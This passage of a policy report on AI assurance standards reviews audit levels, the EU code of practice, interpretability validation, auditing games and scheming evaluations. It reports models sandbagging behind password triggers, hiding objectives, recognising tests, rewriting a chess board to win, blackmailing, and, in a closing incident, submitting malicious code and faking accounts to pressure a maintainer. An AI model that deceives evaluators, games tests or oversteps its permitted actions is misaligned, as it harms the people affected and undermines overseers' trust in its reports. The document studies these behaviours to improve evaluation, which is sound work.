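| AAL-4, very high | Verify continuously with several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

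Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits.

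The levels offer a way to include interpretability without prescribing a technique. At AAL-2, auditors use their access to a model's internals to investigate "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms. A standard could require that access and let auditors decide how to use it. Under the same proposal, each finding would state the conditions under which it is valid, and would lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

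But the scale mostly measures protection against mistakes and deception by the company. An AAL-3 auditor could establish beyond reasonable doubt that the developer ran its scheming test exactly as described, and the test could still measure the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at that level.

### The EU's code as a working example

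Leading developers have already agreed to a text of roughly this kind. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for providers of the most advanced models. According to the Commission's page on the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the text and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among those that signed the code, but xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Although the code comes from outside the consensus system, it is the best available example of an open-ended duty to evaluate.

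Signatories to the code promise to carry out "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". The code does not list which evaluations qualify, but its glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The duty therefore changes as research advances, without anyone amending the text, and a test that was good enough in 2025 might not be in 2027. A provider that relies on a method as state of the art has to keep a justification and show it to the EU's AI Office on request.

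The methods that the delegation cares about appear in the chapter with very different force:

| Subject | What the chapter contains | What a signatory has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | The word does not appear. A lack of "explainability or transparency" is a possible source of risk, and evaluators get access to the model's activations and gradients "as appropriate" | Consider the risk and provide suitable access, but not carry out any interpretability work |
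| Propensities | Evaluations cover the model's tendencies as well as its abilities. The listed tendencies include misalignment with human intent and "power-seeking" | Evaluate the tendencies relevant to a risk, by a method of its choice |
| Deception under test | The definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms | Use techniques that minimise this risk |
| Deliberately misaligned models | "Model organisms" are one example in a list of evaluation methods, without a definition | Nothing specific, since the list only gives examples |

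In AI safety research, a model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a hidden goal, so that they can study the flaw or check whether a test detects it. Activations and gradients are the internal values that mechanistic researchers work with. The code therefore ensures access to the data needed for an interpretability audit but does not require the audit. Alignment evaluations have a firmer place in the code, although providers must define risk levels by what a model can do and may leave out what it tends to do.

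The code's reporting duties come close to an assurance case. Before release, a provider must give the AI Office a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must report all relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It must also update the report if something seriously undermines the justification, such as a material improvement in evaluation methods. For its most capable models, a provider normally updates the report at least every six months.

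Outsiders have begun to turn these open-ended duties into things they can check. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports with the duty to bring out a model's full ability. It records, for example, flexible computing limits in cybersecurity tests and results from five attempts at some tasks on chemical, biological and similar weapons. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests questions about the system prompts (standing instructions) that providers must disclose, such as whether they differ widely from those that third parties have extracted from the same products.

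GovAI's question is a good model for a standard because the assessor compares the provider's account with evidence that the provider does not control. "State of the art" is harder to check this way, because experts can disagree about which methods are at the forefront, and the best existing scheming test may still be poor. The code partly allows for this by requiring a safety margin that reflects the evaluations' limitations, but it leaves the provider to choose the size of the margin and defend that choice.

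### Can anyone judge the argument?

Critics could reply that standardising claims and evidence only replaces one hard question with another. An assessor no longer has to know which test is right, but she has to decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and possibly nobody knows how to do that.

The interpretability result in the file-management case shows how serious this is. Suppose that, before seeing it, the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the model behaves well only because it recognises tests. Call that chance p, and let d be the share of such models that the technique would expose. If the technique never raises a false alarm, the chance that remains after a clean result is:

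p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The technique exposed seven of the ten deliberately trained models. If d is also 70% for the released model, the chance falls from 10% to about 3%. If the released model recognises tests in a way that the technique rarely affects, d might be 10%, and the chance would fall only to about 9%. The developer can report the same clean result in both cases, so the assessor cannot tell from the report which figure is right.

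More evidence of the same kind might not help. If three tests each independently miss 30% of the models they are meant to catch, only 2.7% of those models would get past all three. But if the tests fail for a shared reason, for instance because the model recognises all three, they could together still miss 30%, about eleven times the figure a developer would get by multiplying the three rates.

A supporter of this approach can answer that many cases fail before anyone weighs the evidence. An assessor can notice without knowing d that the logs are incomplete, that the developer reported its best three runs out of 50, or that the claim covers hospitals when the tests covered shops. Given how much the reports in *Audit Cards* left out, such checks would probably find many problems.

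The assessor can also give the disputed interpretability result no weight. If the claim still holds because of the customer trial, her uncertainty about the technique does not matter. If the claim fails, the developer has to narrow it, as Barnett and Thiergart, and Vishwarupe and colleagues, would require. A committee could write this into the standard: "The provider shall state which claims it would withdraw if evidence from methods without independent validation were excluded." An assessor can verify that the statement exists and test whether it is correct.

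A committee can measure whether assessors agree with one another. It could give ten assessors the same set of cases, some with planted flaws, and count how many flaws each assessor found and how often their verdicts matched. Doing this before a standard carries the presumption of conformity would be sensible, because otherwise a developer might gain legal credit just for a well-written document.

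The answer is weakest for the most capable models. The tests, the customer trial and the interpretability work may all depend on the assumption that the model cannot recognise or evade scrutiny. If the assessor assumes that it can, the evidence supports little more than a statement about the runs themselves. That statement would be accurate and more informative than a pass mark from a poor test, but a regulator could not use it to decide whether the model should go on sale. The committee could reasonably limit its standard to what developers must record and disclose, and leave the acceptable level of risk to regulators or to the sector standards that Bisconti and Galisai have in mind.

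## Whether interpretability findings can be validated and reproduced

Whichever approach the committee prefers, it needs to know whether a second laboratory can check an interpretability finding. If one can, the committee has less reason to wait, and an assessor can give the finding more weight in an assurance case. The answer differs between techniques and between uses of the same technique.

### How the main techniques work

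As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. Probes, sparse autoencoders and causal interventions all work on these activations.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads activations. To build one for deception, an investigator might collect 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive replies and record the activations h at one layer. A computer then finds weights w and a constant b that make this score high for the deceptive replies and low for the honest ones:

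score = w · h + b

She chooses a threshold, and the probe flags any new reply that scores above it. However, the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanied deception in her examples. If her deceptive replies were longer, it might just be detecting length. Even a probe that identifies deception correctly shows only that the information is present at that layer, not that the model uses it.

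A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that breaks activations into simpler parts. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The SAE therefore approximates the activations x as a sum of directions d, each multiplied by a strength z:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training adjusts the SAE to approximate x closely while keeping almost all the strengths at zero. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one feature, such as legal terminology. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 directions on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model whose activations are lists of 2,304 numbers. Nobody can label that many features by hand, so researchers usually have a language model read the passages in which a feature is most active and write a description. Another model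 then checks the description, for instance by judging whether the words highlighted in a passage activated the feature.

In a causal intervention, the investigator changes some of a model's activations and observes the effect on its output. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested a model on a riddle about *The Lion King*, which it answered with "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" fell to 24%. Removing 18 random neurons left the probability of "Scar" at 91%. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, accepts this as a causal experiment but asks how much it explains.

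Researchers can "remove" a neuron by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on a different prompt, and the choice can change the result. Yavuz compared these methods on a small model that was choosing between two possible capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But giving the selected neurons their values from other capital questions did not change the answer. The model depended on these neurons, but their activations were nearly constant across questions, so they held no evident information about any particular country. Two assessors could therefore test the same neurons with different replacement values and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

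A committee would have to settle at least these points for each technique:

| | Probe | Sparse autoencoder | Causal intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Labelled examples, and harmless text for measuring false alarms | The text used for training, and the number of training runs | The prompts, and the source of the replacement values |
| Layer | The layer, and which tokens to read | The layer, the number of directions and how many may be active | The components and the tokens to change |
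| Threshold | The score that raises an alarm | How active a feature must be to count as present | How large a change in the output counts as an effect |
| Success metric | Hit and false-alarm rates on new kinds of text | Whether features recur across training runs and outperform random ones | The effect compared with that of suitable control interventions |

An interpretability result can depend on the data used. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a case in which researchers used chat conversations to identify an SAE feature for refusing requests. The feature failed to generalise when they gave the same model ordinary web text. A standard that named the technique but not the data would let the developer choose the data.

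### What auditing games have found

In an auditing game, one group plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it. The organisers know the fault, so they can score the investigators, which is impossible for a model whose faults nobody knows. In a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward system. The result is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate any particular tool's success rate.

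In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess it. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

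With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them used the target model's internals. They used a second AI model to write varied prompts, for example ones that made the target continue a piece of raw text. On the easiest group of models, the five tools that used internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, these five tools slightly lowered the investigator's success rate.

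Some useful cases are not visible in the averages. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator found this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone but in eight with an SAE. The SAE had revealed features related to AI governance, which the investigator could then ask about. Two of the tools that needed no access to internals succeeded 15 times each. In another case, the SAE revealed features for programming competitions, but the investigator did not work out that the model was cheating on software tests.

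"Honesty steering", which adds a direction to a model's activations that is meant to make it more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. This was partly because steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have, so an auditor who relied on those admissions would have reported faults that nobody had planted.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder task that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners set investigators. A "red team" prepared five models, two of which deliberately did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the investigators. After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified only one model correctly, fewer than the three they would have got right by calling every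 model harmless. They missed one of the two underperformers and labelled all three harmless models as underperformers.

Probes did better than reading transcripts or varying the prompts, and correctly indicated deception in one of the underperforming models. But the distracting habits also triggered the probes, and the investigators were unsure how far to trust the results. In a second phase, the investigators could train the models and got two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this method for now. It removes underperformance without anyone having to detect it inside the model, so a standard would need to cover it in a different clause from interpretability audits.

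Methods that used model internals did better than other methods in the sandbagging game but worse in AuditBench, so a committee could not infer from either result that one kind is generally better. The planted faults may also be poor substitutes for natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly on one behaviour may leave traces that make it easier to audit, while the red team in the sandbagging game was free to make its models unusually hard to detect. Marks worked on all three studies, so it would be useful for an unconnected group to repeat them.

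### Use before a model's release

Developers already use these techniques to assess new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview devotes about 30 pages of its alignment assessment to analyses of the model's internals. These cover destructive actions, concealment of wrongdoing, and signs that the model recognised a test without mentioning it. The researchers also suppressed the internal representations of that recognition. The assessment also includes reports from pilot users, automated behavioural audits and external testing, so interpretability is one source of evidence among several, as it would be in an assurance case.

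In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware, while taking these actions, that they were transgressive. If correct, this finding is valuable because a model that represents a rule and breaks it anyway needs a different fix from one that misunderstands the rule. An outside laboratory would need access to the model's internals to repeat the analysis. It would also want to know how often the same internal patterns appear when the model is doing something harmless.

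The cards show that a leading developer finds the methods useful enough to spend considerable effort on them. A standard also requires evidence that other people would reach the same findings, and most published work on that question is about small open models.

### Scores that random features can match

Researchers usually validate an SAE by scoring it on several tests and treating a high score as a sign that it has found the model's real features. Korznikov and colleagues checked this with artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, the SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally seem respectable. Yet three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones. This is a particular worry for safety because the SAE would miss a feature for some rare kind of misconduct.

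The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. Despite that result, a committee might have reason not to specify it, because Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that TopK was less stable than an older design. They trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Two auditors who followed identical instructions could therefore get largely different lists of features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a list is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete inventory of what the model uses.

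For real models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which they kept some parts random. These should do badly if the tests measure what the SAE has learned:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Matching features to descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding single features for known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
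| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the versions with random parts could still learn a little, because its directions could move up to about 37 degrees from where they started. The comparison therefore does not fully show that random features work just as well, but the tests still cannot certify an SAE.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with SAEs trained on networks that have learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, a family of open language models, with random numbers. In many settings, the SAE features still got description scores close to those from the trained models, even though the features were different. Those from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those in the later layers of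 trained networks were more abstract, a difference the standard score did not measure.

The automated scoring may not depend on the descriptions. According to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), the way researchers construct the test data gives away many of the answers. A rule that used these clues but not the descriptions beat the language-model scorers on every stored set of one common test. The paper recommends printing the best such rule's score beside every result, which a committee could easily adopt as a reporting requirement.

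### Several explanations of one behaviour

Interpretability researchers often try to find the circuit responsible for a behaviour, and an audit report might name one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2, an early language model, that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found one set of connections that did the task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing any of them. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, about what chance would produce. Each set passed the usual test of sufficiency, because it did the task perfectly with the rest of the network switched off. Each also passed the usual test of necessity, because accuracy fell to about 46% when only that set was switched off.

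Even a network small enough to search completely can have tens of thousands of possible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to report whether exactly one of two inputs was on. It contained 85 circuits that did this perfectly, and each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations. The number of explanations fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once, so large models might have fewer in proportion to their size, but nobody has shown that they have only one.

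Yavuz found the same problem in small language models, using questions like the *Lion King* riddle. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, whose answer was "Simba", usually changed the model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba". A few of the 12 were often enough, and in 17 of the 28 cases where copying all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

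The choice between explanations can matter to an auditor. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. One neuron makes the model use the masculine form. If that neuron detects doctors rather than male people, the model is biased because it assigns gender by profession. The training text fits both explanations equally well, so the auditor would need sentences about female doctors or men who are not doctors.

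Some of this disagreement may be less serious than it looks. Bayat Makou, Niu and Dutta (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from Pythia models copying sequences of words. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but each kind also worked on the other's examples. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the search methods pick one of many equivalent descriptions of a single mechanism.

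The two results are compatible, because Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for circuits with little in common. Two honest auditors would probably find circuits that differ in detail but do much the same thing, so a standard should compare what the circuits do instead of counting shared connections. But a developer with something to hide could search as Chen and colleagues did and report whichever circuit looked most harmless.

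Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation must be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. Similarly, a committee could accept any explanation that correctly predicts what a model will do or how an intervention will change it. This seems the right test for a standard, though many circuits would fail it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on one version of a task held for another version in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

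A circuit identified for one task may also support others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks in five models. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task about as much as disabling a different task's circuit, because the circuits shared most of their large components. An auditor who disabled a "deception circuit" and saw deception stop might therefore have only impaired the model generally. Circuits made of individual neurons overlapped only between closely related tasks.

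### Attempts at common measures

Several shared benchmarks now make results easier to compare. MIB scores circuits and other causal findings, AxBench tests how well methods can steer a model towards a concept, RAVEL tests whether they can locate a concept, and SAEBench evaluates SAEs. But these benchmarks share the problems above. For example, the fact-editing test that SAEs with random parts passed came from RAVEL. Chen and colleagues also object that MIB rewards the smallest circuit that does the task, which assumes there is one essential mechanism to find.

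The most complete proposal for common measures comes from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026. They would evaluate every method in five respects:

- Attribution faithfulness asks whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches what happens when someone changes that component.
- Completeness asks how much of the behaviour the identified components account for.
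- Stability asks whether the finding survives changes that should not matter, such as a new random start or a rephrased prompt.
- Causal validity asks whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
- Human interpretability asks whether people predict or repair the model's behaviour better with the explanation than without it.

Each respect has formulas. For causal validity, they include:

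necessity = 1 − (performance with the components disabled ÷ normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only those components active ÷ normal performance

specificity = effect on the target behaviour ÷ sum of the effects on all behaviours tested

High necessity and sufficiency scores can look like strong evidence for a circuit that is barely specific to its task. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of a task right, 27% with a circuit disabled and 72% with only the circuit active. The circuit's necessity is 0.7 and its sufficiency 0.8. If disabling it lowers accuracy by 63 percentage points on this task and by 60 and 57 points on two unrelated ones, its specificity is 63 ÷ 180, or 0.35, barely more than the third that a completely unspecific circuit would score. A report that left out specificity would be badly misleading, and Barez and colleagues want researchers to report all five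 respects, not just the favourable ones.

The formulas still depend on choices that the framework leaves open. Necessity changes with the replacement value, as Yavuz's capital questions show, and specificity changes with the list of other behaviours. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are not uniquely correct, that thresholds may be arbitrary, and that a full evaluation could be impractical for large studies. They call the framework a starting point for standardisation. Once a committee had fixed the open choices, it could use the framework to require providers to report the five properties, but not to set a pass mark.

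*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gives a more specific procedure for checking the stability of automated description scores. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times, changing only one factor, such as the random draw. She then calculates the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between features. A value below 0.5 means the scores are unreliable and she should interpret them with caution. The procedure resembles ISO's approach to repeatability, and a committee could adopt it with little change. It would not detect a score that is stable but measures the wrong thing.

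Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability can serve as a form of evaluation only if its claims meet three scientific criteria. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible across runs and small changes, and it should predict failures that nobody has yet observed. They judge that many current mechanistic interpretations fall short of these criteria. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours, the same change does not work reliably on similar inputs, and several features can appear to control one behaviour.

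Barez co-wrote both this paper and the review, so their agreement is not independent support. Still, the criticisms match what separate groups found in experiments, and a committee could turn the standards into questions for an assessor to ask. For example, the assessor could ask a developer to predict in writing what an intervention will do before carrying it out, and then compare the prediction with the result.

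### What an alarm means when misalignment is rare

Even a well-validated detector can be easy to misread. Imagine a probe that catches 90% of the runs in which a model takes a concealed action, and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. These figures are invented, because Taylor and colleagues had too few models to estimate real ones. AuditBench cannot supply a false-alarm rate either, since every model in it has a planted behaviour. If the model takes a concealed action in one of every 1,000 runs, a developer that monitors 100,000 runs can expect these results:

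| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed action | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No concealed action | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are genuine. A run without an alarm still has about a 1 in 9,900 chance of containing a concealed action, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test. The general formula for the share of genuine alarms, with r for the rate of concealed actions, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate, is:

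share of genuine alarms = rh ÷ [rh + (1 − r)f]

If r were 40%, which was the proportion of underperforming models in the sandbagging game, then 98% of the same probe's alarms would be genuine. A developer could therefore validate a probe on a balanced set of examples, report excellent results, and find that nearly all its alarms in real use were false. For half the alarms to be genuine when r is 1 in 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, the developer would need more than 3,300 harmless runs without an alarm.

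The probe is still useful for deciding which transcripts to read. At five minutes per transcript, a reviewer could check all 1,089 alarms in about 91 hours, whereas reading all 100,000 runs would take more than 8,000 hours. She would find 90 of the 100 concealed actions if she could recognise them.

It is much less useful for deciding whether a model passes. A model that never took a concealed action would produce about 1,000 alarms, so a clause demanding no alarms would fail every model. A limit of 1,050, for example, would separate the harmless model from the one in the table. But if the harmless model's false-alarm rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, it would produce about 1,100 alarms and look worse than the model with concealed actions. The double negatives in the sandbagging game show that harmless habits can cause false alarms. A pass mark would therefore require a precise false-alarm rate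 for each model and type of task, which nobody can yet provide.

### Which techniques are ready for a standard

The evidence supports different answers for different uses of the same technique:

| Technique and use | Ready for | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Causal interventions with controls, to check a claim about particular components | Recommendation | Others can repeat them, and the controls expose known errors |
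| Probes, to select transcripts for review | Description | They helped in the sandbagging game, but their error rates are unknown |
| SAEs, to suggest what an auditor should investigate | Description | They revealed some planted behaviours, but their features change between training runs |
| Circuits, as one account of a behaviour | Description | An assessor can test the account, but others may fit equally well |
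| Probes, as a pass-or-fail test | Neither | Small changes in the false-alarm rate can reverse the verdict |
| Limits on named SAE features, such as "deception" | Neither | Two laboratories may not find the same feature |
| Automated description scores, as proof of understanding | Neither | Random networks can score nearly as well |

A Technical Report could still mention the last three uses as mistakes to avoid, but should not present them as ways to show that a model is safe.

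The single entry under "recommendation" is a judgement, and some committee members would dispute it because most of the experiments behind it used small models. It would place little burden on developers, however, because it applies only to those that choose to rely on an interpretability finding. The committee could write: "A provider that attributes a behaviour to particular components should report the effect of changing them, and compare it with the effect of changing random components, the effect of using replacement values from other inputs, and the effect of the same change on unrelated behaviours." On the capital questions, the first comparison would have supported attributing the behaviour to Yavuz's 12 neurons, but the second would have shown that they held no information about the country. Li and Subramani's circuits failed the third comparison.

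## Whether tests for scheming and misalignment measure what they claim

The committee would not need interpretability if behavioural tests were good enough on their own. An assessor can give a model a task, record what it does and count the concealed actions without access to its internals. But the count depends on how the scenario was written, how the graders scored the transcripts and whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

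### How an assessor builds a scheming assessment

A scheming assessment needs a conflict between goals, an opportunity to act covertly, a rule for scoring the transcripts and enough runs to estimate a rate. In the file-management test, these might be:

| Part | Example | A choice that changes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict | The model has to finish moving the company's files, but a memo reveals that a new model will replace it first | How strongly the instructions stress the goal |
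| Opportunity | The model can switch off a monitoring program | Whether it also has an honest way to reach the goal |
| Scoring rule | A run counts if the model switches off the program and denies it when asked | Whether leaving the fact out of a report also counts |
| Rate | 60 of 3,000 runs count, or 2% | How many different scenarios the runs cover |

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reviews many published tests. In one, researchers told a model to make public transport more efficient and to do so "at all costs". The model then learned that its developers had a contradictory goal, and that it could take an unethical action such as disabling an oversight mechanism. Models sometimes did so. The emphatic instruction made the conflict clear, but it made it hard to tell whether the models were scheming or just following instructions.

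Another test looked for deliberate underperformance. The researchers told a model to advance mathematical research, but added that nobody would deploy it if it got more than half of its answers right. The model scored lower with this warning than without it. With both scores, the assessor does not have to guess how many mistakes the model would have made anyway.

Scoring rules can be broad. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. The study also counted unexpected moves as "hacks" because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but Summerfield and colleagues pointed out that it might instead have been playing badly.

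When a test produces thousands of transcripts, another AI model usually grades them, and someone has to check its grading. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) several times revised a monitor that looks for cheating, to reduce false alarms. It then ran the monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor could still miss cases, AISI treated the results as lower bounds on how much cheating occurred.

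An assessor who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. If the grader catches a share h of the concealed actions and wrongly flags a share f of the other runs, then:

true rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (h − f)

If the observed rate is 2%, and the grader catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the true rate is about 1.3%. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of the others, the estimate falls to zero. A committee that asked for the observed rate but not the grader's error rates therefore couldn't interpret the result.

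### How automated auditors test alignment

Scheming assessments look closely at a few situations. To learn how a model behaves across a wide range of situations, developers increasingly use other AI models. In an automated audit, a person writes a short "seed instruction", such as "find out whether the model will hide a mistake from its manager". An auditor model turns this into a scenario and converses with the model under test, often playing both the user and the computer system. A judge model then scores the transcript against written criteria. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety document that accompanied the model, includes example seed instructions, the criteria and a section on "realism filtering", which aims to remove artificial scenarios.

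Anthropic audited Claude Mythos Preview in 2,300 sessions over about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, part of an outside summary of the model's card. The audit therefore covered many scenarios but ran each only about twice on average. If a model misbehaved in 10% of runs of a scenario, two sessions would miss it 81% of the time.

The audit scores each type of behaviour from 1 to 10, and lower scores are better on the safety measures. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, from the same summary, reports a score of about 1.4 for Mythos Preview on misaligned behaviour. An average of 1.4 could mean that 60% of transcripts scored 1 and 40% scored 2, which would be reassuring, or that 95% scored 1 and 5% scored 9, which would not. A standard should therefore require the share of transcripts above a stated score as well as the average.

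Developers mainly use these scores to compare models. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit, ahead of Mythos 5 and two other models, and later described Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour. Such comparisons are fair if every model faces the same audit, but Anthropic added real computer tools to the audit when it tested Mythos Preview. Earlier scores would be comparable only if it audited the older models again.

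An audit can also miss a problem because the auditor does not think to look for it. In AuditBench, the AI investigator usually missed the planted behaviour when it could use only ordinary chat. Real audits may do better, since they use stronger models and more sessions, but nobody knows how many naturally arising faults they miss. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed evaluations with monitoring during training and use, and with auditors who try to provoke failures. It also describes where each approach falls short.

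### Lessons from ape language research

Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at AISI, argued that most research on scheming was not rigorous enough to support strong claims either way. They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Those researchers wrote down the most impressive signs, such as a chimpanzee's "water bird" for a swan, without working out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded everything his chimpanzee, Nim, signed, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

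Some well-known evidence of AI deception is similarly anecdotal. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how the model tried to hire a worker to solve a CAPTCHA and claimed to be blind. Accounts often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring service and did the browsing. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

The objection about control conditions is probably the most useful to a standards committee. Models make mistakes and sometimes waver between contradictory instructions, so an assessor should not treat perfect behaviour as the baseline. Summerfield and colleagues suggested testing whether the same wavering appears with a harmless cover story. For example, researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better. If the model wavers between desserts as often as over shutting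 itself down, the shutdown result is little evidence of self-preservation.

Suppose a model takes a concealed action in 60 of 1,000 runs when it has something to gain, and in 50 of 1,000 runs of the same scenario when it does not. The difference is one percentage point, with a standard error of about one point, so chance could easily explain it. A developer can avoid giving a misleading impression by reporting both rates. The 6% alone would seem much more alarming than the evidence supports, and the difference alone might hide real errors that matter to customers.

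Summerfield and colleagues also criticised researchers for lacking a theory of what would count as scheming. In one study, a model blackmailed an employee, but the researchers acknowledged that they had ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and had put it under strong pressure. The study shows that the model can produce blackmail, but not how often it would do so in an ordinary office. Summerfield and colleagues also objected to phrases such as "the model knows it is being evaluated", because a program that can tell test transcripts from real ones does not necessarily apply that distinction to its own situation.

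They did not argue that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future models, and they said that not every criticism applies to every study. Some researchers had also made narrower claims than their readers did. One team that caught a model lying about insider trading called its result an "existence proof" and declined to estimate how likely the behaviour was. A single well-documented case is enough to show that the behaviour exists, but not to estimate how often it occurs, which most clauses on scheming would need.

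### An incident outside the script

Evidence from 2026 partly answers the objection that test scenarios are contrived. In a cybersecurity test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

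This test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to tempt the model into deceiving strangers. Nine out of 43 runs is 21%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%. The figure also applies to a model without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

AISI, an outside body, and Anthropic, the developer, then investigated the behaviour separately. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated replications of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so.

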